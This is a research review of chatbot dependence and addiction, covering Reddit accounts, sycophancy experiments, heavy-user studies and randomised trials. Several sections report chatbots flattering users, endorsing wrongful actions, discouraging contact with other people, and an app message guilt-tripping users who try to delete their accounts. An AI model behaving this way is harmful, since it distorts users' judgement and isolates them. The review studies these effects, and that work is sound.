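Many respondents linked these habits to a loss of confidence. One felt almost helpless without a chatbot when facing a new problem, despite knowing they could learn without it. A better scale could include questions based on these accounts, although the accounts cannot show whether anyone's abilities had declined.

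### People who call themselves addicted

People describe more severe problems on Reddit. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit communities in which people described their own addictive use. They believe chatbots draw people in by giving them exactly what they want for very little effort, which they call the "AI genie" phenomenon.

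Three researchers coded the entries and identified three types of use. They assigned a main type to 224 entries.

| Type | Entries | Pattern of use | What drew people in or made them vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist Roleplay | 125 | Immersion in fictional worlds and characters | Escape from daily life, admired characters, a history of excessive daydreaming |
| Pseudosocial Companion | 86 | Attachment to a chatbot as if it were a friend or partner | Loneliness, constant approval, a sense of intimacy |
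| Epistemic Rabbit Hole | 13 | Compulsively asking open-ended questions | Curiosity and instant answers |

Sexual use appeared in 23 entries, and Shen and colleagues treated it as possible within any of the types. They also pointed to product design, such as a Character.AI message warning users who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. Of these, 109 (55%) described salience, the most common symptom, in which the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts and behaviour. Conflict with other parts of life appeared in 63 (32%), difficulty managing emotions in 47 (24%), relapse in 45 (23%) and withdrawal in 38 (19%). One person spent whole days on roleplay at the expense of schoolwork. Another kept deleting and reinstalling an app, and felt physical pain when doing anything else. Difficulty managing emotions was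 about twice as common in the companion group as in the roleplay group.

Salience is common in the Reddit entries, but it isn't a sure sign of addiction, because the definition used covers both preoccupation, which can be mere enthusiasm, and use that dominates behaviour. Conflict and relapse are better evidence of a serious problem.

Shen and colleagues did not find a pattern of tolerance, in the sense of needing ever more time. Some people mentioned spending longer, but more often their use spread to new conversations, new tasks and new kinds of emotional support. A measure of total minutes could miss the chatbot's growing role in someone's life, such as when a person who began by asking it for recipes later asks it whether to leave their partner.

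In 79 entries, people said whether something they had tried had helped. Thirteen found that simply stopping or cutting down helped, and 15 did not. Substitutes did better among those drawn to roleplay, where 18 of 19 entries about hobbies or alternatives such as writing stories, drawing and roleplaying without AI were positive. Making real connections helped all four people in the companion group who reported trying it and none of the three in the roleplay group. One person who had gone years without kind human contact deleted the app, got back in touch with old friends and made new ones. These numbers are very small, and people who found a substitute that worked may have been more likely to write about it. But it makes sense that someone who misses inventing stories would need a different replacement from someone who misses company.

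### What forum posts can show

Forum posts can show that an experience occurs and reveal forms of it that a questionnaire would miss. They also include reports from people who might never join a study, and a pseudonym may make it easier to admit to something embarrassing. If several people independently describe deleting an app, reinstalling it and neglecting their studies, the problem is worth taking seriously, even though nobody has verified their reports.

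The Reddit posts cannot show how common the problem is, because there is no count of the users who had no trouble. They also cannot show which type is most common among users in general. Roleplay may rank first in the table because people who roleplay with chatbots are more likely to gather on Reddit. People who compulsively look things up may think of themselves as productive and never post about it.

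The search method also shaped the results. Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", and kept posts that fitted existing definitions of behavioural addiction. They then coded symptoms using a list drawn largely from the same research on behavioural addiction. People who call themselves addicted are likely to report symptoms of addiction, so finding those symptoms is only weak evidence of a distinct disorder. The posts also can't show whether the chatbot caused a person's distress or the distress came first.

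These limits help explain why the Reddit study and the survey of young adults differ so much. The Reddit study selected people because they described addictive use, while the survey recruited people who used a chatbot at least once a week. Severe cases can exist but be too rare to affect the answers of 74 young adults who feel dependent.

### Is chatbot addiction real?

Some psychologists object to the idea of chatbot addiction. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, counted at least four scales for "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They argue that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and that research on chatbots had not provided it. They compare the concern to earlier moral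 panics about new technologies, and warn that it could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

The weaknesses of the questionnaires support much of this objection. A scale that gives Marek and a sleepless student the same score can make enthusiasm look like illness. Dagnino and colleagues, who consider problematic use a concern, also say that most scales are based on the untested assumption that it works like gambling or gaming addiction.

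Shen and colleagues reply that failing to recognise real problems also harms people, and offer the posts' accounts of conflict and relapse as examples of the consequences that critics had found missing. Dongwook Yoon, the study's senior author, says in UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) that AI addiction causes many harms while "some researchers deny it's even a real issue". The posts make it hard to maintain that nobody suffers serious consequences, but without clinical assessments they do not establish a new addiction.

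Chatbot use can impair a person's life even if it doesn't warrant a new diagnosis. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviews risk factors and possible mechanisms without presenting problematic use as an established disorder. *Are you on the internet or using screen based devices*, which covers internet use in general, recommends the term "problematic use" over "addiction", partly because many troubling patterns fall below the threshold for a clinical disorder. A student who fails a term after months of late-night roleplay needs help with sleep, coursework and whatever they were escaping from, and a counsellor can offer that help without deciding whether the student is addicted.

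The label still affects the kind of help people get. "Addiction" may suggest that everyone should give up chatbots, but fewer than half of the Reddit entries about stopping or cutting down said that doing so helped. Researchers would learn more by interviewing a broad sample of users about sleep, work, relationships and control over their chatbot use, then checking which questionnaire answers identify those who are struggling.

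## When does relying on a model for approval or beliefs become harmful?

Everyone depends on other people for beliefs and approval. Most people believe that smoking causes lung cancer without having read a study on it, and most feel better when a friend tells them they handled something well. If Joan's habit of asking a chatbot to approve her messages is a problem, it must differ in some way from these ordinary cases.

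### Relying on others for beliefs

*Epistemic Dependence*, by the philosopher John Hardwig (1985), argues that relying on experts is often more rational than thinking for oneself. Someone without evidence for a claim can still have good reason to believe it if they have good reason to think an expert has done the necessary inquiry. Experts rely on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. A person who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

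*The Virtue of Epistemic Autonomy* rejects the idea that epistemic autonomy, or thinking for oneself, requires intellectual independence. In *Why Think for Yourself?*, Matheson (2022) observes that thinking for oneself seems part of a healthy intellectual life, even though it usually isn't the best way to find the right answer.

Hardwig's argument supports relying on an adviser only if the adviser has looked into the matter. A chatbot may have good grounds for what it tells Joan about a medicine, but when she asks whether her partner's short reply means anger, it has only the reply and her side of the story, while her partner knows the answer. Hardwig also allowed laypeople to reject an expert's view if the expert has a stake in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is giving in to social pressure. He thought bias was a greater danger for laypeople than for the expert's peers, who can test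 the arguments themselves. A chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear is a similar reason for doubt.

### Relying on others for approval

*Contingencies of self-worth* (Crocker and Wolfe, 2001) builds on William James's idea that people's self-esteem rises and falls with their success in the areas on which they have staked their worth. Ohio State University's *Contingencies of Self-Worth (CSW) Scale* describes a questionnaire that covers seven such areas, including academic competence, virtue and other people's approval. Among students applying to graduate school, acceptances and rejections changed self-esteem more in those who had staked their worth on academic success. People who relied on more external sources of worth tended to have lower well-being.

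According to Crocker and Park (2011), the theory also predicts that people will work harder to boost their self-esteem in the areas that matter to them, and will try to avoid drops. A chatbot that nearly always approves offers the boost with little risk of a drop, so someone who has staked their worth on approval has a strong reason to keep going back.

A related problem is excessive reassurance-seeking, which the psychologist Thomas Joiner and colleagues defined as a lasting tendency to keep asking others to confirm one's worth, even after they have done so (quoted in Evraire, Dozois and Wilde, 2022, *The Contribution of Attachment Styles and Reassurance Seeking to Trust*). The meta-analysis *Excessive reassurance seeking, depression, and interpersonal rejection* (2008) found a correlation of 0.32 with depression across 38 studies and of 0.14 with rejection by others across 16. In one of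 the six studies in *Excessive Reassurance Seeking*, people who later developed depressive symptoms had scored higher on reassurance-seeking before they had any symptoms.

Seeking reassurance is not always harmful. Evraire and colleagues cite a study in which women who were anxious about their relationships felt worse the day after seeking reassurance, while other women felt better.

In the standard account, when someone keeps asking for reassurance, friends give it at first, then become frustrated and pull away. A chatbot doesn't become frustrated, so the user avoids a painful rejection but also loses the sign that they are asking too often.

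These ideas suggest four possible signs of harmful dependence: the person loses their other sources of approval or beliefs, the model tends to agree with them, they stop checking its answers, and they become distressed or unable to act without it.

### Other sources drop away

Relying on a single source is risky because nobody else is there to correct its mistakes. It isn't always harmful, since a patient can do well with one good doctor. The chatbot also may not have caused the reliance, because some people had nobody to ask before they started using one.

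*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) tested whether an agreeable chatbot draws people away from other people. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks.

People generally preferred to take personal advice from close friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the agreeable chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The agreeable chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), though the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. A person's preferred adviser can therefore start to change before their social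 life does, and counting the hours they spend with friends would not reveal the change. The effects were small, and the researchers had chosen topics where uncritical support was likely to be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

### The source tends to agree

A person can consult many sources and still learn little if all the answers pass through something that favours what they want to hear.

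Suppose Ruth wants to leave her job and asks her sister, a former manager, a careers adviser, a friend in the same trade and a colleague who left last year. Suppose also that leaving is as likely to be right as wrong, and that each adviser independently gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each is then 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely to say "leave" if leaving is right as if it is wrong. If all five say "leave", multiplying the five ratios gives odds of about 69 to 1 that leaving is right, so Ruth can be almost 99% confident.

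Now suppose the five send long emails, and Ruth asks a chatbot what each one recommends, having already told it that she longs to leave. It reports every "leave" correctly but presents 80% of the "stay" emails as "leave", perhaps by stressing the one encouraging line in a doubtful message. The chatbot will report "leave" for any given adviser 94% of the time if leaving is right and 86% if it is wrong. Each "leave" report now multiplies the odds that leaving is right by only about 1.09, and five of them bring the odds to about 1.6 to 1.

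| What Ruth hears | Chance that leaving is right |
|---|---|
| "Leave" from five advisers directly | 99% |
| "Leave" from one adviser directly | 70% |
| "Leave" from five advisers, through the chatbot | 61% |
| "Leave" from five advisers, through a chatbot that always reports "leave" | 50% |

Ruth can truthfully tell a friend that she consulted five people, but she has learned less than she would have from one phone call. The number of people is misleading because it doesn't show whether any of them could have told her "no". If a "stay" does reach her, it counts for as much as one heard directly, because this chatbot never invents disagreement. She could avoid the problem by reading the emails herself.

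Human advisers aren't fully independent either. All five heard Ruth's version of events, and her sister may want to please her. How much worse a chatbot is depends on how readily it agrees with her.

### What agreeable answers do to people's judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. In an example described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were supposed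 to take their rubbish home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 US participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma where most people would judge them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either agreeable or critical. Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table gives the estimated effect, in points, of an agreeable reply compared with a critical one.

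| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Wish to use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, agreeable answers raised people's belief that they were right by about 25% and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by about 10%. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, but only 50% did after agreeable ones. Neither a warmer tone nor an AI label significantly changed how much agreement swayed people, so telling users that they are talking to a machine probably wouldn't protect them.

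The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people humbler, rather than agreement making them more self-righteous. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared agreeable and neutral chatbots. A single agreeable conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams measured different things, so their results don't conflict, but the effect of agreement alone may be smaller than the difference reported in *Science*. Even so, someone deciding whether to apologise is worse off if a chatbot withholds justified criticism.

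The *Science* paper's title also overstates the experiments' findings by using the word "dependence." Participants were about 13% more willing to return to an agreeable adviser, but that doesn't show they were unable to manage without one.

### The person stops checking

It is normal to accept claims without checking them. Hardwig noted that scientists rarely repeat one another's experiments unless the result is important and something looks wrong. Not checking becomes a problem when mistakes are likely and a check would be easy. Joan, for example, could easily check by asking her partner.

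Agreeable answers may make people feel they don't need to check. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeable or a neutral chatbot, then imagined raising it with someone they would normally confide in. Those who used the agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected to need more effort to make the other person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations). These are small differences in expectations, and the study didn't record whether anyone skipped the conversation.

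People may also fail to notice that they need a second opinion. Participants in the *Science* experiments often described agreeable models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Where the researchers measured perceived objectivity, people who thought their adviser was more objective were also more influenced by its agreement.

Depending on a chatbot for approval can look like too much checking. The International OCD Foundation's *Distinguishing Information-Seeking and Reassurance Seeking* (2014) contrasts people who ask a question once and accept the answer with people who ask repeatedly to feel less anxious. *Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* compares such reassurance-seeking to compulsive checking, and adds that it can shift responsibility for a feared harm to someone else. Joan, for example, might check every message to her partner with the same chatbot.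 If a message goes down badly, she can tell herself that the chatbot approved it.

### Its absence causes distress or paralysis

The Centre for Clinical Interventions' advice for carers lists signs that reassurance-seeking has become a problem. The person may become distressed when they can't get reassurance, lose the ability to calm themselves, ask about smaller and smaller matters, or be unable to decide or act until someone else reassures them.

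Distress at losing access to a chatbot is ambiguous evidence of harm. People grieve when a close friend moves away, and this doesn't mean that the friendship was bad for them. An inability to act without the chatbot is stronger evidence, especially if the person used to manage alone. An example is Joan, if she used to text "running late" on her own and now can't do it without the chatbot's approval. But this inability may go unnoticed for a long time, because a chatbot is almost always available.

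### People with no one else to ask

For some people, the alternative to a chatbot is talking to nobody. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and followed some of them through diaries and later interviews. Several had lost access to therapy because of its cost, a change of job or a move. Others had friends but didn't want to burden them. One participant wished they had a person to talk to, but said "I don't". Participants valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged, and getting help putting their feelings into words.

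The same interviews contain evidence of harm. One participant said that a chatbot's constant questions had made them "spiral worse", and that talking to a human therapist later resolved the problem. Another thought that the chatbot encouraged overthinking. A man who had formed a romantic relationship with a chatbot persona noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" after cutting back, and was distressed when OpenAI discontinued the model behind it. Many participants recognised the flattery and told their chatbots to stop, but they had to keep correcting them, which is hardest to do when upset.

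These accounts are a good reason not to simply take the chatbot away. But they can't show that the chatbot is better than nothing, because the study had no comparison group and excluded people in acute distress.

A lack of other support only partly explains why people turn to AI for emotional support. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health concerns who had used AI this way. About 40% had no one they trusted to talk to, but 71% were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both. The most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden or worry another person (62%). About 31% said they couldn't afford professional help.

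Three-quarters of respondents often found the conversations helpful, and only 3% often found them harmful. However, 54% said the chatbot had encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. People who reported these behaviours also tended to report relying more on AI (a correlation of 0.35), but they did not use it for emotional support significantly more often (0.07).

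A chatbot's responses may affect whether people turn to other people for support. In the survey, people whose chatbots had suggested talking to a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted. People who used AI in place of human support were more likely to have had a chatbot encourage them to keep talking. These are correlations, but they fit the view of Ashleigh Golden, a clinical psychologist quoted in The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026). She sees value in using a chatbot to sort out a messy feeling before taking it to a partner, but sees danger when the chatbot "stops being a bridge and becomes a destination".

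### Reliance that a person endorses

Adults are usually entitled to decide whom to rely on. Anthropic takes a similar view in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. When people rely on Claude for emotional support, Anthropic wants it to provide that support while showing that it cares about them having other good sources of support.

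The chatbot people prefer in the moment may not be the one they would endorse after thinking about it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 55% most wanted to continue with the agreeable one. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked what mattered in emotional support, respondents rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations highest of seven qualities and emotional warmth lowest. The two studies involved different groups, so this evidence is only suggestive.

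The test works well for Marek, who knows what he is delegating and can see whether the code runs. It is less reliable for someone whose judgement the chatbot has already influenced. If Joan asks the chatbot whether she relies on it too much and it reassures her, her endorsement is itself a result of that reliance. Endorsement also means less when someone has few good alternatives. The participant who wished for a person to talk to had accepted the chatbot as the best option available, and might stop using it if a friend or an affordable therapist became available.

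A person's objection to their reliance on a chatbot is therefore better evidence than their approval of it. Someone who says that a chatbot keeps them overthinking has noticed a problem despite the comfort it gives them. Approval carries more weight if the person knows that chatbots tend to agree, has talked it over with someone else and has tried going without. Joan could show a friend a month of her requests and spend a week sending messages without the chatbot's approval before deciding whether she is happy relying on it.

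## Are the heaviest chatbot users the most dependent?

Heavy users are more likely to show signs of dependence on a chatbot, but most show few. The main evidence comes from two studies that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab released in March 2025. One looked at ordinary ChatGPT users, and the other was a four-week trial. In both, emotional involvement was concentrated in a small group, and the links with time spent are only correlations. Later studies have tried to determine whether heavy use causes problems or results from them.

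### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

Phang and colleagues studied people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode because they expected speaking to encourage affective use more than typing does. They compared heavy users, who had ranked in the top 1,000 by voice messages on at least one day, with a random sample of people who used the same feature. The heavy users were an extreme group, since ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users by early 2025.

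The researchers looked for emotional content with 25 classifiers, each a language model instructed to answer one question about a conversation, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user "honey" or "sweetie". Five broad classifiers ran first, covering loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence. Classifiers for more specific signs, such as expressions of affection, ran only on conversations that a related broad classifier had flagged. This saved computing, but any conversation that the broad classifiers missed also counted as free of the specific signs.

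On average, heavy users' conversations triggered the classifiers more often than the comparison group's. For a few classifiers, including the one for pet names, the rate was more than twice as high.

Heavy users differ widely from one another, which these averages don't show. Phang and colleagues ranked about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English to ChatGPT by how often their conversations triggered each classifier. For most classifiers, most users had few or no conversations that triggered the classifier, often fewer than 1%. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, where a small number of people showed them in more than half of their conversations.

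Frequent emotional signs were therefore unusual even in a group chosen for extreme use. But the researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, and a user who often expressed affection might hardly ever have mentioned loneliness. The share of heavy users who frequently showed at least one sign could therefore be well above 10%. These signs also don't prove dependence, since someone can tell a chatbot about a bad day and then phone a friend.

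The researchers also surveyed users through an 11-question pop-up and received 4,076 replies, 1,743 of them from heavy users. Heavy users' answers were broadly similar to those of the other group, but they were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The voice feature was at first available only on phones, but the survey appeared only on the ChatGPT website, so it missed people who talked to ChatGPT on their phones and never opened the site.

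Phang and colleagues could compare survey answers with conversations for about 400 people. Those who called ChatGPT a friend expressed affection and sought support in a larger share of their conversations. This is some evidence that the classifiers detect what they are meant to, at least on average.

If heavy use made people steadily more attached, signs of attachment should have become more frequent. For heavy users with at least 14 days of activity, the researchers fitted a trend to the daily share of conversations that triggered each classifier. Most trends were flat or downward, though a small group of users showed a rise. But people entered the study only after they had become very heavy users, so the trends would not show any earlier growth in attachment. Some may also have qualified during an unusually intense week and then returned to their normal habits.

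The design leaves out light users like Joan. Phang and colleagues chose heavy users because they assumed that affective use and heavy use go together, and they did the detailed rankings only within that group.

### Time and dependence in the four-week trial

The trial recruited 2,539 people, 981 of whom completed it and received $100. Fang and colleagues divided them into nine groups of about 109, one for each combination of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and topic (personal, non-personal or open-ended). A personal prompt might be a request for help reflecting on what the person was most grateful for, and a non-personal one might be about how historical events shaped modern technology.

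Most participants used the chatbot for little more than the required five minutes a day. The average was 5.32 minutes, and the heaviest user averaged 27.65. Joan's twenty minutes would have placed her among the heaviest users in this study. Marek's six hours are 13 times the heaviest participant's daily average.

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialised less with other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. These results were adjusted for each person's scores at the start. Emotional dependence had the largest coefficient, at 0.10, compared with −0.05 for socialising, 0.04 for problematic use and 0.03 for loneliness.

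Phang and colleagues divided the participants into tenths by total time using the chatbot and found the clearest changes in the top tenth, where socialising fell and dependence and problematic use rose. When they ran their classifiers on the trial's conversations, total time predicted emotional engagement better than any other factor they examined. Among people who could choose their topics, casual conversation and small talk took up a larger share as use increased. People in the top tenth had most often been assigned an engaging voice with no set topic.

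This is the strongest evidence for time as a warning sign, but the link is modest for any one person. Total time had a correlation of −0.22 with the change in socialising, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation. Dependence was also low throughout the sample, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. Many of the people whose scores then rose were probably still far from needing the chatbot to get through the day.

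Adjusting for people's starting scores accounts for the possibility that heavy users were lonelier to begin with, but not for events during the study, such as a job loss in the second week, that might both increase use and reduce social contact.

The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole sample over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

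### What the researchers randomised

The trial's causal evidence is about the mode and type of conversation, and the reported results changed when the paper was revised. In the March 2025 abstract, Fang and colleagues reported that voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank at high levels of use. Personal topics slightly increased loneliness but tended to lower dependence. In the abstract of the October 2025 revision, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but still report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

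The March results come from comparing people who had spent the same amount of time with the chatbot. The table gives average use in each condition and the coefficients from that comparison. Negative coefficients mean less loneliness or dependence than in the reference condition.

| Assigned condition | Average minutes a day | Loneliness | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | Reference | Reference |
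| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Open-ended topics | 6.02 | Reference | Reference |
| Personal topics | 5.12 | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| Non-personal topics | 4.92 | No difference reported | No difference reported |

Comparing text and voice users who spent the same amount of time can undo the benefit of random assignment, because the mode affected how long people stayed. Six minutes a day was well above average for someone typing and about average for someone using the engaging voice, so a comparison at six minutes matches an unusually keen typist with an ordinary speaker. If keen users are more prone to dependence, voice will look protective even if it has no effect. This may explain some of voice's advantage in the March version.

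Voice and topic may still matter despite the lack of significant effects. Five minutes a day for four weeks is a small dose, and participants were assigned a voice, and often a topic, that they might not have chosen. Phang and colleagues expected this artificial setting to reduce affective use.

### Dependence after talking about budgets and history

In the March results, extra time was associated with a larger increase in emotional dependence among people assigned non-personal topics than among those who chose their own (a difference in coefficients of 0.05). This looks especially odd because someone who discusses budgeting with ChatGPT seems unlikely to become emotionally dependent on it.

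The same people lost less social contact as their time with the chatbot increased, so they may have come to need it for practical help without withdrawing from anyone. The questionnaire asks whether people always need the chatbot to be available, and a person could agree because they need it for work. Milton and colleagues' survey of young adults fits this explanation, since hardly any of those who called themselves dependent used chatbots for companionship.

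Selection could also explain the result. Participants could use their accounts freely after the daily task, so a heavy user in the non-personal group may have spent five minutes asking about history and the next twenty discussing a quarrel with a sister. A dull task gives people little reason to keep chatting, so those who continue may be the ones who most need something else from the chatbot.

This result may also be due to chance. The March analysis tested whether time mattered differently in four conditions, for four outcomes each. A strict correction for those 16 tests would require a p-value below about 0.003. This result, at 0.006, would not pass, though the one for social contact, at 0.001, would. Given the revised abstract, it would be unwise to conclude that practical conversations are riskier than personal ones, but the 0.006 result is still a reason not to assume that practical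 conversations are safe.

### Users of companion apps

People use general assistants both to code and to confide, so hours of use might be more informative on an app that people use mainly for company. Research on Character.AI suggests that even there, what those hours indicate depends on how people spend them.

For a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* (2026), Stanford researchers surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom donated chat histories containing 413,509 messages. People who used the app for companionship tended to have lower well-being, and the link was stronger among those who used it more intensively or disclosed more about themselves. Two people who spend the same hours on the app could therefore fare quite differently. The disclosure result is the opposite of the usual one in human relationships, where opening up tends to help, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions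 May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. The researchers suggest that chatbots can't share anything personal in return and may respond badly to emotional messages.

The donated messages probably underrepresent the heaviest users, because more intensive users were less likely to donate their chats. People who disclosed more were more likely to donate. Other studies of dependence that rely on volunteered conversations may have the same problem.

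In a survey of 404 companion chatbot users, usage did not directly predict loneliness. The researchers' statistical model explained about half of the variation in loneliness, and the factors that mattered included neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of a person's social network, and problematic use. Some users seemed to gain social confidence from their chatbots, while others were at risk of further isolation.

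"Directly" matters because hours could still have an indirect effect. Suppose that long hours lead some people to lose control of their use, and that losing control makes them lonely. A statistical model that already includes problematic use would then show no separate effect of hours, even though they started the process. The survey shows only that hours add little once the other factors are known, not that they don't matter.

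*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, provides a more direct comparison of time and dependence. People who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, especially if they had few human connections. But among the companionship users, those who were more emotionally dependent were lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for how often they used it. The survey took place at a single point in time, and the researchers say that their measure of dependence needs further validation.

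### Does loneliness lead to heavy use?

Heavy use may result from loneliness or a need for reassurance, a possibility researchers call reverse causation. Measuring people's use and loneliness at least twice helps to test for it, because researchers can then check whether earlier use predicts a later change in loneliness and whether earlier loneliness predicts a later change in use. Folk and Dunn (2026) did this in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, which followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They found evidence for both directions, but with different measures of loneliness.

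| Measure | Did chatbot use predict it later? | Did it predict later chatbot use? |
|---|---|---|
| A single question about emotional isolation | Yes, more social use predicted more isolation | Not part of the reported evidence |
| A broader, more stable measure of social connection | No significant link | Yes, feeling less connected predicted more social use |

It is therefore too strong to say the study found that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other. People may turn to chatbots because of a lasting lack of connection, and that use may then affect a more changeable feeling of isolation. The two measures might also differ in quality, since a single question is a noisy measure of loneliness. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. PsyPost adds that the study relied entirely on self-reports.

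*Living with AI Companions*, a second year-long study, suggests that heavy use can come before more personal use. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app more intensively at the start used it more for companionship and disclosed more to it a year later, even after adjustment for their initial levels of both. People who initially came mainly for companionship also used the app more intensively later, but early disclosure did not predict heavier use.

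Intensity of use at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. It was linked to lower well-being only through continued heavy use, and that indirect link was tiny, about 0.03 standard deviations. Time spent with other people seemed to account for much of the association, since heavier users saw others less and people who saw others less felt worse. But the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside current chatbot use, so heavy use may have reduced time with friends, or people with fewer friends around may have used the chatbot more.

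Heavy users were also less likely to return to the study, with the odds falling by about 37% for each additional standard deviation in intensity of use at the start. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but no correction can show what happened to the people who left. Some may have given up the app without trouble, and others may have been doing badly.

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave survey in China, linked feeling supported by chatbots to loneliness in two opposite ways. Students who felt more supported at the second wave were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more social anxiety later, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried a statistical model that separates lasting differences between students from changes within each student, but it didn't produce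 a usable result. The findings could therefore partly reflect lasting differences between students who feel supported by chatbots and those who don't.

### Experiments that change people's use

Researchers can avoid reverse causation by deciding at random who uses a chatbot. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. A control group carried on as usual. The OpenAI and MIT trial had no such group. The French study included 12,365 people, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

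Compared with the control group, the people who had the conversations became lonelier and less satisfied with life, reported more depressive feelings and ate more dinners alone. They still tended to find the conversations pleasant. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that talking to an AI might in some cases prolong rumination and leave a person less inclined to go out or call somebody.

This is good evidence that chatbot use can cause loneliness. But the researchers assigned a daily personal conversation, so the experiment doesn't show that each extra hour of any kind of use does the same. It also concerns loneliness, which may accompany dependence but differs from it. In a smaller trial, 183 participants either chatted with a companion bot for at least ten minutes a day or played word games. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in their social health or relationships, though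 a trial of that size could easily miss a small effect.

Whether someone talks to a person or a chatbot may matter more than how much they talk. 404 Media describes an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues in which some new college students exchanged messages with another person and others with a chatbot instructed to be a supportive friend. Both groups sent between eight and ten messages a day, but only the students messaging a person became less lonely.

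Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so even practical use may replace small interactions with other people.

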